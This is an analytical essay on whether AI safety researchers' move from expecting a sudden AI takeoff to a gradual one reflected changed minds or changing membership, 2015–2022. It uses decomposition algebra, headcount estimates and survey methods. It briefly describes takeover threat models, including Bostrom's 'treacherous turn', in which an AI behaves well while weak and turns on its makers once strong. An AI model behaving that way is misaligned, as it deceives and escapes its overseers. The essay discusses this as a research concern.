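# Selection effects in who joined and stayed in AI safety, 2015–2022

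## What AI safety researchers believed about takeoff, and how that changed

AI safety researchers try to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. In 2015 the field had a few dozen people, most of them at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded, or the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. By 2022 the field had grown roughly tenfold.

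Around 2015, AI safety researchers commonly assumed that the decisive step would come suddenly, with one AI system pulling far ahead of everything else. By 2022, many more of them expected powerful AI to arrive gradually. Researchers may have weighed the arguments and changed their minds, or the field may have gained many people who had never held the older view and lost some who did. The second explanation would be a selection effect, meaning a change in a group's average opinion caused by changes in its membership rather than by anyone changing their mind. Both could have happened at once, and it is hard to say how much each contributed without first being clear about what people believed.

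### Speed and discontinuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and people usually picture a single system far surpassing the rest of the world. A gradual takeoff, which many authors call a slow takeoff, takes years, and weaker but economically important systems come first.

The working definition of a discontinuity comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a 2018 review by AI Impacts, a small research project that Katja Grace leads. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less whatever people can.) A technological advance is a discontinuity if it pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress. Its size is the number of years the old trend would have needed to reach the same point. On this measure,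 the ratings of chess programs jumped in 2007 by a bit more than five years' worth of progress.

Progress can be continuous and still very fast. Introducing a 2023 model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, the blog Astral Codex Ten compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which rises without sudden jumps but is very steep. In Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and clearly superhuman systems follow within another year. This is what the supposedly slow side of the debate expects. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* adds that a smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date than a sudden one, because AI helps to build better AI throughout, whereas in the sudden scenario nobody applies it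 seriously to AI research until near the end.

It is hard to tell what researchers believed about takeoff because "slow takeoff" has more than one meaning. Some people have used it to mean that AI gradually surpasses human ability over decades or centuries, and others to mean that the transition takes a few years with no sudden jump. Two researchers who both report moving towards "slow takeoff" may therefore hold quite different views.

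### Why a jump mattered

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was the fullest statement of the older view. One of its main ideas is an intelligence explosion, in which an AI that is good enough at AI research improves itself, becomes better at the research, and so improves itself faster. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that such a loop would almost certainly either stop quickly or keep accelerating. Steady, moderate growth would require the returns on each improvement to shrink at just the right rate, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why they should.

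Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), written at the Future of Humanity Institute early that year, sets out how the book's argument fits together. In this account, the danger comes from the alignment problem (the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) and capability jumps discontinuously, so an existential catastrophe is likely.

That argument depends heavily on the jump. Bostrom worried that one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to take control of the world, which requires the leading system to be far ahead of the runner-up as well as far ahead of people. He also worried about a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong enough to win. If capability rises smoothly, earlier and clumsier systems should try the same deception and fail visibly. And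 if the world spends years with AI at each level of ability, engineers can watch small accidents and fix what caused them. Without the jump, both worries are weaker, and so is the conclusion that somebody has to solve the problem completely before the first powerful system exists.

### The gradualist essays of 2018

The economist Robin Hanson had already argued against a sudden takeoff in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. On 24 February 2018, Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, published a new case for gradual takeoff in an essay called *Takeoff Speeds*. The same day, Grace announced the AI Impacts review, which also made a new case for gradual takeoff, in a short blog post.

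Christiano made the disagreement testable by defining a slow takeoff as one in which there is a complete four-year period in which the world economy doubles before there is any one-year period in which it doubles. At recent growth rates a doubling takes about two decades, so even this slow takeoff would seem explosive to most economists. He argued that a somewhat worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have nearly as large an impact. Somebody will therefore build the worse version first, and the world will already have changed a great deal by the time the better one arrives. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that before there is an AI that improves itself very quickly, there will be one that does so less quickly.

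Christiano thought the best argument against his view was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. They are close relatives with similar brains, but only humans have built a technological civilisation, which suggests a threshold that AI might also cross. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering. AI developers, he argued, would try to make every model as useful as they could, so the machine equivalent of a chimpanzee would be far more capable than a chimpanzee.

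AI Impacts started from the track record of technology in general. It found that advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress were rare, and had verified around five, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. It then reviewed eleven reasons for thinking that AGI would be an exception. Some fail because they would apply to nearly everything. An AGI can be copied at little cost once a developer has one, but so can all software, and new programs seldom cause a jump because each replaces one that was only slightly worse. Feedback loops are also common, and they rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate. Other reasons depend on what one chooses to measure. Nuclear weapons were a huge leap in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in destruction per dollar, and if a threshold promises a large reward, developers should be willing to spend heavily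 to reach it, which offsets much of the gain.

Neither author claimed to have settled the question. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Grace (2018) called the question open in the review *Will AI see sudden progress?*. Many people who had thought about it, Grace wrote, put substantial probability on a "local takeoff", one confined to a single project, so the review was probably missing something. Grace also found the debate disappointing so far "in terms of anyone changing anyone else's mind". This is one person's impression, but Grace had followed the argument closely and had no motive to play down the gradualist side's success. If it is right, the debate had persuaded few people by early 2018.

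The essays' effect on readers is less clear. One commenter on Christiano's essay reported moving towards continuous takeoff, mostly because of the passage on chimpanzees. Another reported moving away from it, having expected a stronger argument from Christiano. A reader of the forum copy of Grace's post, *Will AI See Sudden Progress?*, later described a strong move towards continuous takeoff "from a position of ignorance", which is different from giving up a belief in sudden takeoff. MIRI's researchers, the best-known defenders of the sudden view, posted only brief replies at the time. More than a year later, other researchers were still saying they were surprised that no full answer had come.

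### How much of the older case went

By 2019, there were enough new arguments for Adamczewski to sort them by which parts of Bostrom's case they kept. Christiano and Grace dropped the discontinuity but kept the alignment problem. They worried that even if progress was gradual, AI systems with slightly wrong goals would take over more and more of the economy until human values no longer steered the future. They took no firm position on whether this would count as an existential catastrophe, so it was unclear whether they kept that third part of Bostrom's case.

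Other people also stopped basing their concern about AI on the alignment problem. They worried instead that criminals or dictators might misuse AI, that it might make war between great powers more likely, or that competition might slowly erode what people value. None of these dangers depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and Adamczewski thought they would rarely be existential in scale. Nobody had yet developed any of the newer arguments in as much detail as Bostrom had the old one.

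Adamczewski's catalogue of arguments doesn't show how many people held each one. Adamczewski acknowledged this and asked members of the field to say which argument actually motivated them, because it was often unclear. A researcher can also spend a whole career on sudden takeoff while giving it, say, a one in five chance of happening, because it would be so bad. A shift in what people write about may therefore reflect a change in what they think is worth working on, rather than a change in their estimate of the odds.

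The philosopher William MacAskill went further than Adamczewski in a podcast interview. He suggested that the older and newer arguments had little in common except their conclusion, and that many of the field's most prominent people no longer made Bostrom's arguments. If so, the field should be worried, because people who keep a conclusion while replacing their reasons for it may not have had good reasons in the first place.

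Some researchers replied that the shift was much smaller than this, and that the field had lost confidence in one claim about the period before human-level AI but kept most of the original view. They read Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments as requiring only that progress be extremely fast once machines match people at everything, including AI research. That is compatible with gradual progress up to human-level AI, with AI speeding up research a little at first and then a lot. Christiano accepted that progress would be extremely fast after that point. He said in an interview that people in the field roughly agreed that progress would already have exploded by the time human-level AI existed, and that they disagreed mainly about what would come before.

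I think that reply is right about speed and about the alignment problem surviving without a jump, but it answers the rest of Bostrom's case less well. AI Impacts judged that a decisive strategic advantage, or a single deployment on which everything depends, arguably does require a large discontinuity. Grace thought a takeover without one was possible but less likely. Even without a discontinuity, a team three months ahead on a very steep curve might still have a commanding lead. But a smooth run-up would provide warnings and the chance to learn from mistakes, and how much of either there will be affects what safety researchers should do now.

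Since 2015, researchers' views may have changed a lot on whether to expect a discontinuity, but hardly at all on whether AI will go from human level to far beyond it within a year or two. The size of the measured shift may therefore depend on which question researchers are asked.

### An exchange in 2019

A 2019 forum discussion raised the question of whose views had changed. One researcher, who had studied the arguments for AI risk and found the traditional ones unconvincing, said this was not unusual in the field. More people now seemed to accept continuous takeoff, the researcher said, and the arguments had shifted. Asked which of Bostrom's core claims had lost support, the researcher named the idea of a single project leaping ahead of the world before any rival could get close. Many colleagues found that idea suspicious, and a number of people were wary of discontinuities in general,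 though some researchers still thought a fast takeoff likely.

Another participant suspected that much of the shift came from different people doing the writing, not from anyone changing their mind.

The first researcher agreed that this made sense but thought it didn't rescue the old arguments, because the new people would have used them too if they had been convincing. A third participant objected that a field can take up new problems without rejecting old ones. For example, researchers had recently begun to write about inner alignment, the risk that a trained system ends up with goals that differ from the ones its training rewarded. Bostrom had not discussed this in 2014, but that didn't show he was wrong. The first researcher agreed that inner alignment was a refinement of the older worry, but thought Christiano's picture of human values slowly losing influence was too different from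 Bostrom's to count as one.

If newcomers didn't use the old arguments, that may be evidence that the arguments were weak, but it depends on how the newcomers formed their views. If they had all read *Superintelligence*, compared it with the gradualist essays and sided with the essays, their choice would be evidence against the older case, and it would hardly matter that they were not the same people as the veterans. They might even be better judges than the veterans, because they would have no earlier position to defend.

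Suppose researchers trained in machine learning, took jobs testing safety methods on existing systems, and picked up from their colleagues the view that takeoff would be gradual. They would have adopted that view without rejecting the argument for a sudden jump in capabilities, which some of them may never have come across. Their silence about that argument would be very weak evidence about whether it is sound.

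Some researchers who joined the field after 2015 may already have known Bostrom's argument that year, thought it weak, and stayed out until someone offered them a better one. Their doubts are some evidence against it, but a poll that reached them in 2015 would have found the same doubts. Their arrival changed whose opinions are counted within the field, and is not new evidence against Bostrom's argument.

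A change of mind among the veterans would be stronger evidence. They knew the older case in detail, and some had built years of work on it, so they had reasons to hold on to it. We would still need to know why they changed their minds, since people also drift towards their colleagues' views, and by the end of the decade many of the veterans' colleagues were newcomers.

Nobody in the 2019 discussion had a count of how many researchers held each view. The researcher who saw growing acceptance of continuous takeoff relied on conversations, and the participant who attributed it to a change in who was writing relied on a general sense of who was publishing. Both could have been describing the field accurately, but neither could say whether the people who expected a sudden jump in 2015 had changed their minds or still expected one and had become a smaller part of the field.

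## How a field's average view can change, and how fast this field grew

Two polls of AI safety researchers, one in 2015 and one in 2022, would have shown how far the field's average view moved. To explain the move, the pollster would also have needed to track individual respondents and sort them into stayers, who appear in both polls, leavers, who appear only in the first, and entrants, who appear only in the second. Simple algebra can then divide the change among these groups. There is more than one defensible way to divide it, and the choice matters a great deal in a field that grew as quickly as this one.

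### The accounting

A poll can express some opinions as a number, such as the percentage of people who expect a fast takeoff. For one such opinion, S0 is the stayers' average at the start and S1 is their average at the end. L0 is the leavers' average at the start, and E1 is the entrants' average at the end. The leavers' share of the field at the start is l, and the entrants' share of the field at the end is e.

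At the start the field consists of stayers and leavers, and its average is

(1 − l)S0 + l·L0 = S0 + l(L0 − S0)

At the end it consists of stayers and entrants, and its average is

(1 − e)S1 + e·E1 = S1 + e(E1 − S1)

Subtracting the starting average from the final one gives

Change = (S1 − S0) + e(E1 − S1) − l(L0 − S0)

S1 − S0 is conversion, the change in average view among people who stayed in the field throughout. The entry effect, e(E1 − S1), is the gap between the average views of entrants and stayers at the end, multiplied by the entrants' share of the field. The exit effect, −l(L0 − S0), has a minus sign because leavers' views no longer count towards the average. If the leavers were keener on fast takeoff than the stayers, their departure lowers the average.

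Economists use the same formula for firms. Melitz and Polanec (2015) derived it in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* to explain why an industry's average productivity rises. The average can rise because existing firms improve, productive new firms open, or unproductive ones close.

Nothing in the algebra forces anyone to compare entrants with what the stayers think at the end. One can just as well compare them with what the stayers thought at the start. Since E1 − S1 equals (E1 − S0) − (S1 − S0), the same total also splits as

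Change = (1 − e)(S1 − S0) + e(E1 − S0) − l(L0 − S0)

The exit effect is the same as before, but an amount e(S1 − S0) has moved from conversion to entry. That amount is small if entrants are a small part of the field. If a field grows tenfold, however, entrants make up at least nine-tenths of it, so at least nine-tenths of the stayers' change of view is counted as entry.

### An example with invented opinions

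Suppose a field starts with 30 people. Five leave, 25 stay and 275 join, for a total of 300. These sizes are roughly realistic, but the opinions that follow are made up. All five who leave expected a fast takeoff. Of the 25 who stay, 80% expected one at the start and 40% do at the end. Of the 275 who join, 20% expect one at the end.

At the start, 25 of the 30 people (83.3%) expected a fast takeoff. At the end, 10 stayers and 55 entrants did, or 65 of the 300 people (21.7%). The share fell by 61.7 percentage points, although the number of people who expected a fast takeoff more than doubled.

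For the same people with the same opinions, conversion accounts for 40 of those 61.7 points (65%) if we compare the entrants with the stayers' final view, but 3.3 points (5%) if we compare them with the stayers' original view.

The 65% comes from calculating how far the average would have moved if nobody had joined or left, which is how Melitz and Polanec define the contribution of surviving firms. In the example, the 25 stayers' average would have gone from 80% to 40%. The 5% comes from calculating how much smaller the fall would have been if the stayers had never changed their minds. In that case, 20 stayers and 55 entrants would expect a fast takeoff at the end, and the field's average would be 25% instead of 21.7%.

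The 40-point fall among stayers is the figure to use for judging whether the arguments persuaded the people who knew the older case. For explaining why a 2022 poll looks so different from a 2015 one, the figure to use is the 3.3 points, because by 2022 the stayers are a twelfth of the field and their opinions have little effect on the result. Averaging the two percentages gives 35%, which isn't useful for either question.

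Melitz and Polanec argue convincingly that entrants should be compared with the stayers' final level. If every firm in an economy becomes more productive at the same rate, while a few typical firms close and a few typical ones open, a sound method should attribute none of the growth to the openings and closings. But comparing the new firms with a level from earlier in the period makes them look like an improvement, because every firm has improved since then. In Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000, when productivity rose by 40 to 50%, this kind of error misattributed up to 10 percentage points of growth.

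The same thing could happen in AI safety. If everyone in the field came to expect a gradual takeoff after watching the same AI systems improve, and newcomers shared the view current when they arrived, comparing newcomers with the opinions of 2015 would make it look as if they had brought the change with them. Comparing them with later opinions instead has a different weakness, because it gives the same credit to 25 stayers who changed their minds whether the field ends up with 30 people or 3,000.

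### Entrants who change their minds after joining

Both formulas use only the entrants' opinions at the end, so they miss changes of mind after joining. Somebody who joined in 2017 expecting a fast takeoff and came to expect a gradual one in 2020 is a convert in the ordinary sense, but polls in 2015 and 2022 would record them only as an entrant who expects a gradual takeoff.

Changes in entrants' opinions after they join can matter more than anything the original members did. Suppose that in the example 50% of entrants expected a fast takeoff when they arrived, and that their average later fell to 20%. Let A be their average on arrival. The entry term e(E1 − S0) is then the sum of e(A − S0), the effect of who came, and e(E1 − A), the effect of entrants' later changes of opinion. Those later changes account for 27.5 points of the fall. Adding the stayers' 3.3 points brings conversion to 30.8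 points, half of the total.

| Points of the 61.7-point fall due to | Entrants compared with stayers' final view | Entrants compared with stayers' original view | Entrants' later changes counted as conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | 40.0 (65%) | 3.3 (5%) | 30.8 (50%) |
| Entry | 18.3 (30%) | 55.0 (89%) | 27.5 (45%) |
| Exit | 3.3 (5%) | 3.3 (5%) | 3.3 (5%) |

More frequent polls would record most of these later changes, because someone counted as an entrant in one poll would count as a stayer in the next. They would also include people who joined after the first poll and left before the last, whom those two polls miss.

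An average can also hide changes of mind in opposite directions. In the example, 20 of the 25 stayers expect a fast takeoff at the start and 10 do at the end. Perhaps only 10 people changed their minds. Or perhaps 15 gave up the belief and the five who didn't hold it at the start adopted it, so 20 people changed their minds. Only a poll that tracks individuals can distinguish these cases.

None of this is a causal analysis. The 5% calculation assumes that entrants would have held the same opinions even if no stayer had changed their mind. If a researcher changes their mind and then trains 10 students, the students' views count as an entry effect, even though they might have learned different views from a supervisor who hadn't.

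### How many people there were

Applying any of this to the real field requires headcounts. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) contains the most detailed one for the end of the period. McAleese listed the organisations that worked on reducing existential risk from AI and estimated how many full-time-equivalent researchers each had, using staff pages, author lists, LinkedIn and answers from people who worked there. The totals were 277 technical researchers and 86 non-technical researchers, who worked on subjects such as policy and governance. McAleese rounded these to 300 and 100.

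The technical researchers worked in the following places.

| Where they worked in 2022 | Technical researchers |
|---|---|
| Independent researchers, students, trainees and others | 80 |
| University groups, including 25 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley | 58 |
| OpenAI (20), DeepMind (20) and Anthropic (15) | 55 |
| Other organisations founded in 2021 or 2022, such as Redwood Research and Conjecture | 54 |
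| MIRI | 10 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 10 |
| GoodAI | 10 |

In 2015, most of the field worked at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. By 2022, those two had 7% of its technical researchers, and three AI companies had 20%. Anthropic and the other organisations that opened in 2021 or 2022 had about 69 people, a quarter of the total.

But a new organisation can consist of people who were already in the field. The Alignment Research Center was founded in 2021, and Paul Christiano, who worked there by 2022, had been writing about AI safety for years. The table clearly shows that the institutions changed, but it is weaker evidence of how much the people did.

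McAleese gave a range of 99 to 558 for the number of technical researchers. McAleese got the two ends by adding up the lowest plausible figure for every organisation and then the highest, so the true total could be near either end only if most of the estimates were wrong in the same direction. That could happen if McAleese's definition of a safety researcher was too broad or too narrow. McAleese cautiously concluded that the right order of magnitude was still about 100.

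The row of 80 people outside the listed organisations is the hardest to estimate. McAleese first estimated it from the authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. A reader pointed out that several of the leading authors worked for organisations already in the table, so McAleese went through the authors one by one and recounted. The new figure had a range of 15 to 150. Another reader thought the first version's 93 non-technical researchers should be about 55, partly because the largest think tank on the list did not specialise in AI safety. Disagreements like these are about who counts as part of the field, and changing who counts can change the average view even if nobody joins, leaves or changes their mind.

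### Rival counts and the rate of growth

Other people's counts were mostly lower. McAleese collected several, all of them for technical researchers:

| Year | Source of the count | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours | about 30 |
| 2020 | An article in Vox | about 50 |
| 2021 | A presentation | under 100 |
| 2022 | Todd again | about 100 |
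| 2022 | Two forum posts | 100–200 and about 150 |

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on which of these figures you compare. Going from 30 people in 2017 to 50 in 2020 is growth of 19% a year. Going from 50 in 2020 to McAleese's 277 in 2022 would mean that the field more than quintupled in two years. Growth probably sped up, given how many organisations were new, but much of that jump must come from McAleese searching more thoroughly and counting more kinds of people.

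Todd's figures have the advantage of coming from one person. They imply growth of 27% a year from 2017 to 2022. But Todd later said that the estimate of 100 for 2022 was off-the-cuff and missed the last year of growth. By then Todd had settled on 300 technical researchers, and said this was more likely too high than too low. Using 300 as the end point raises the growth rate to 58% a year.

*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), written for 80,000 Hours, estimated that about 400 full-time equivalents worked in the field, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. Around three-quarters did technical research. Hilton combined three methods, whose central estimates for technical researchers were 196, 267 and 580. One of the methods was McAleese's own count with small changes, so the agreement between Hilton and McAleese is weaker evidence than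 it looks. 80,000 Hours had previously given a figure of 300, and Hilton presented the increase as a better estimate, not as a sign that the field had grown by a third.

McAleese also fitted a growth curve of 28% a year from 2000 onwards. The number of organisations rose by 14% a year, so the typical organisation grew too. At 28% a year, a field grows five- to sixfold in seven years. The tenfold growth that people usually describe for 2015 to 2022 would require about 39% a year.

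A 2025 revision of the count found roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical researchers, with the technical side growing by 21% a year. It included many organisations that the 2022 version had left out, some of which were not new.

The field's published output grew faster than its headcount. According to an analysis that McAleese cites, Alignment Forum posts and research preprints together rose from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. A small part of the field wrote most of this. McAleese fitted a curve to six months of forum posts, on which about 80 people posted once, 16 posted twice and six posted three times. One author posted far more than the curve predicted. An outsider who judges the field by its publications is therefore averaging over posts, and a few prolific newcomers can shift that average a long way without most researchers changing their views.

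### Why the 2015 figure is unreliable

No count made in 2015 is nearly this detailed, so the curves for the early years are guesses based on when each organisation began and how large it is now.

McAleese assumed in 2022 that every organisation had zero researchers in its founding year and then grew in a straight line. For 2015 this gives about ten technical researchers at MIRI, six at the Future of Humanity Institute and six at DeepMind, a total of 22. McAleese's list includes no organisation that closed before 2022. It also has no independent researchers before 2018, because McAleese treats them as a group that began with the Alignment Forum. The straight-line assumption also rules out the possibility that any organisation shrank.

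The 2025 revision assumed instead that each organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. This gives about 50 technical researchers in 2015 and more than 100 in 2016, because organisations founded in 2016 are counted at their 2025 size from the start. A researcher who was around at the time objected that there had been at most 30 people, and the revision's author agreed that 50 was too high. Another reader noticed that the estimates for past years rise with each revision, as the count adds people who had already been working on AI safety for years. If that pattern continues, the true figure for any recent year may be one and a half to two times the published one.

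The range of 22 to 50 for 2015 is wide, but it still limits how much stayers' changes of mind could have moved the 2022 average. If 277 is about right for 2022, stayers made up at most 18% of the technical field by then, and perhaps only 8%. The rest were entrants. A 40-point fall in the stayers' belief in fast takeoff, as in the invented example, would have lowered the 2022 average by only three to seven points compared with a world in which they had kept their old views.

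That calculation follows from the headcounts and would hold even if every stayer had changed their mind easily, so it doesn't show that the stayers were hard to persuade. It also doesn't show what the entrants believed when they arrived.

### Nobody recorded who left

Measuring the exit effect requires knowing how many people left and what they thought. A headcount shows only the net change. A field that grows from 30 people to 300 may have lost five of its original members or 20.

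The difference can be large. The invented example could produce the same two polls, 83.3% and 21.7%, if 20 of the original 30 people had left and all 20 had expected a fast takeoff. Only half of the ten who stayed would then have expected one at the start. If 40% of them still did at the end, the stayers would have moved by just 10 points. Comparing entrants with the stayers' final view would then attribute 16% of the fall to conversion and 54% to exit, compared with 65% and 5% in the original version. A pollster who had only the two averages and the two headcounts could not tell which version had happened.

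AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in AI safety, is the obvious place to look for the missing records. It has fields for job start and end dates, but its maintainer says that many dates are missing, as are many independent researchers, interns and former staff of the main organisations. Measuring exits would require records of those former staff.

Other researchers have found the same gaps. Hilton, who used the database for one of the three estimates, warned that it might count some people twice or include people who no longer worked in the area. In late 2022, a reader of McAleese's post found that it lacked several well-known researchers and, apparently, whole organisations, including the Alignment Research Center. McAleese's table can't fill the gap either, because it draws on staff pages, which list only current staff.

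So for 2015 to 2022 there is a rough value for e but none for l. Even a complete staff history would supply only the shares. It would not show what the leavers believed unless somebody had asked them before they left.

### How sociologists separate the two

Sociologists have studied the same problem with better data. Firebaugh (1992), in *Where does social change come from?*, complained that discussions of public opinion tend to assume that it changes because individuals change their minds, and ignore the possibility that it changes "because publics change". Americans moved away from traditional views of gender roles between 1972 and 1988, and Firebaugh found that both processes contributed substantially. The replacement of older people by younger ones pushed opinion steadily in one direction, while the contribution of changed minds varied erratically from survey to survey.

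The standard method compares people born in the same year across surveys taken at different times, so it doesn't require following individuals. Researchers can survey a sample of people born in 1950 about their views, then ten years later survey a different sample born in the same year. If the average for that birth year has changed, people in the group must have changed their minds. If the national average has changed but the average for each birth year has not, the change comes from cohort replacement, in which older generations die and younger ones with different views take their place.

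Firebaugh published a simple version of this decomposition in 1989. It uses a regression that predicts a person's opinion from their year of birth and the year of the survey. Multiplying the survey-year coefficient by the number of years covered gives the part due to individual change. Multiplying the birth-year coefficient by the shift in the population's average year of birth gives the part due to replacement.

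*Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) applied the method to the share of Americans who see nothing wrong with same-sex relationships, which rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. Individual change accounted for 57.9% of the rise and cohort replacement for 37.0%. The straight-line model left a small remainder unassigned.

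A single percentage for a long period can be wrong for every part of it, and a steady average can hide two strong movements in opposite directions. Between 1973 and 1991, cohort replacement added 4.8 points, but individuals became less accepting, which took away 4.6 points, so the average barely changed. Between 2002 and 2018, individual change accounted for 78.9% of the rise.

One could try this on AI safety by using the year a person joined the field instead of their year of birth. But people can leave AI safety because of their views on AI, whereas Americans born in 1950 mostly leave the population by dying, which has little to do with their views on same-sex relationships. If 2015 joiners who expected a fast takeoff were more likely to leave, the average expectation of a fast takeoff among those remaining would fall even if nobody had changed their mind, and someone using the method would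 mistake the fall for individual change.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly avoids this problem. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used General Social Survey data on American adults interviewed three times over four years. They tested whether people who change their answer have changed their mind or will go back to their usual view. If people only waver around settled views, the first answer should predict the third just as well as the second does, but if they change their minds for good, the second should predict it better.

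One of their examples shows how much apparent change can be noise. Of 2,259 people who answered a question about abortion after rape in all three interviews, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If they had all just been wavering, about 129 would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. The difference is evidence of lasting change in about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample.

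There was no sign of lasting change on 40% of the 183 questions. On most of the others, fewer than 1% of people changed their minds for good, and the share was below 5% on every question. Gay rights was the clearest exception among political issues, at a time when the subject was prominent and party leaders were changing their positions. One limitation that matters for AI safety is that the method can't detect a change in which everybody moves by the same amount in the same direction.

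Other researchers dispute how rare lasting change is. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that studies with longer-running panels find that people change after major life events. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers asking whether adults change rather than how much.

How opinions change also depends on the subject. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, compared 56 survey questions in eight countries. They found that views on sensitive subjects changed mostly as one generation replaced another, while views on less sensitive subjects changed more within generations. They suggest that people rarely discuss sensitive subjects and so rarely revise their opinions on them.

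These results make the composition account somewhat more likely at the outset, since most adults keep most of their opinions. But AI safety researchers discuss takeoff openly, and some do so for a living, so they are much more likely than a random adult to reconsider their views on it. Kiley and Vaisey found the strongest evidence of lasting change on a survey question about confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. The effect appeared in the panel interviewed before and after a change of president, so people were judging different administrations. Similarly, someone who answered a question about AI takeoff in 2015 and again in 2022 would have had very different AI systems in mind.

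## Arguments as a filter on who joins

At least four-fifths of the people doing technical AI safety research in 2022 had joined since 2015, so the field's average view depended mostly on what newcomers believed. Newcomers are not a random sample of the people who have heard about AI risk, because few people change career to prevent a disaster they think unlikely. Most of those who join have probably heard an argument for the danger and found it convincing, so the arguments in circulation affect who joins.

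### Trammell's model

The 2019 discussion about whose views had changed took place in the comments on a blog post by the economist Philip Trammell, who tried to explain how most people who have studied an unusual claim in depth can believe it even if the case for it is poor. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) reposted the central passage of Trammell's post.

In the model, a person hears a first round of arguments. Each listener's estimate of their strength is the true strength plus a random error that averages zero across listeners. People who find the arguments too weak stop there. The rest raise their remaining objections, hear a second round in reply, and decide again whether to go on.

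Suppose the case has five steps, all of them necessary, and 80% of the people who hear each step accept it and go on to the next. Of 1,000 people who hear the first step, 800 hear the second, 640 the third, 512 the fourth and 410 the fifth, which 328 accept. Four out of five people who have heard the whole case therefore believe it, but if all 1,000 had heard it to the end, only those 328, about one in three, would have believed it.

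The 672 sceptics rejected the argument at different steps. The 640 people who accepted the second step think the 160 who rejected it are mistaken, and the 512 who accepted the third think the same of the 128 who rejected that. Believers can therefore truthfully say that most people who know the case agree with them, and that nearly every sceptic has an objection most listeners reject.

Imagine that 1,000 people hear the first step of a five-step case, and anyone who rejects a step leaves before the next. If 80% of listeners accept each step, 80% of those who hear the fifth will believe the whole case, but only 33% of the original 1,000 will. If 95% accept each step, the figures are 95% and 77%. A poll of people who heard the whole case would therefore find that most accept it, whether the case is the weaker or the stronger one. Following everyone who heard the first step shows a much clearer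 difference, but it requires finding the people who left.

In a forum discussion called *The failure of counter-arguments argument*, one participant could think of only one expert, Robin Hanson, who had seriously engaged with the arguments for AI risk and still rejected them. This would be strong evidence for the arguments if experts had studied them whether or not they found them promising, but experts who thought the first argument weak had little reason to study the rest.

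Reading the sceptics' arguments is better than counting the sceptics. Raemon, replying to Noosphere89, described becoming convinced over four years, partly because the critics, including Hanson, did not seem to understand or address the main points. But in Trammell's model, believers would often get this impression of critics too, because people who leave early haven't heard the later replies.

### Whether the believers would drop out too

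A commenter on Trammell's post doubted that the process would leave a group of believers. If a false claim has enough arguments for it, the commenter reasoned, the people who go deepest are just those who happened to hear the persuasive ones first. They eventually reach the weaker arguments and the counterarguments and give up too. They may even end up with more accurate beliefs than the people who left at the start.

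This is right if each judgement is independent, but much less so if some people are consistently easier to convince by this kind of argument than others. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 listeners accept each argument with a probability of 95% and the other 600 with a probability of 70%. The first argument still convinces 80% of listeners, but the percentage changes in later rounds.

| Of 1,000 people who hear the first argument | Everyone accepts each argument with 80% probability | 400 people accept with 95% probability, 600 with 70% |
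|---|---|---|
| Still believe after 5 arguments | 328 | 410 |
| Still believe after 10 arguments | 107 | 256 |
| Still believe after 20 arguments | 12 | 144 |
| Share of those who heard the tenth argument who still believe after the twentieth | 9% | 52% |

With enough arguments, the second group of believers would disappear too, but few people test a belief 20 separate times. The later tests may also be too easy. 1a3orn, quoted by Noosphere89, points out that a movement with a weak early argument will meet fewer objections to its later ones, because the people who would have objected have gone.

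There is some evidence that people differ in this lasting way. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, FRI) describes eight weeks of structured debate in April and May 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The worried group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments were much use for predicting the future. It is an open question whether the two groups would differ in the same way in debates on other subjects.

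The project also came about as close as any has to making people hear the whole case. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

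So people can know the arguments well and remain unconvinced, as Trammell's model requires. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who already disagreed strongly, and committed sceptics are presumably harder to persuade than the random listener Trammell had in mind.

### Rejecting the argument and never hearing it

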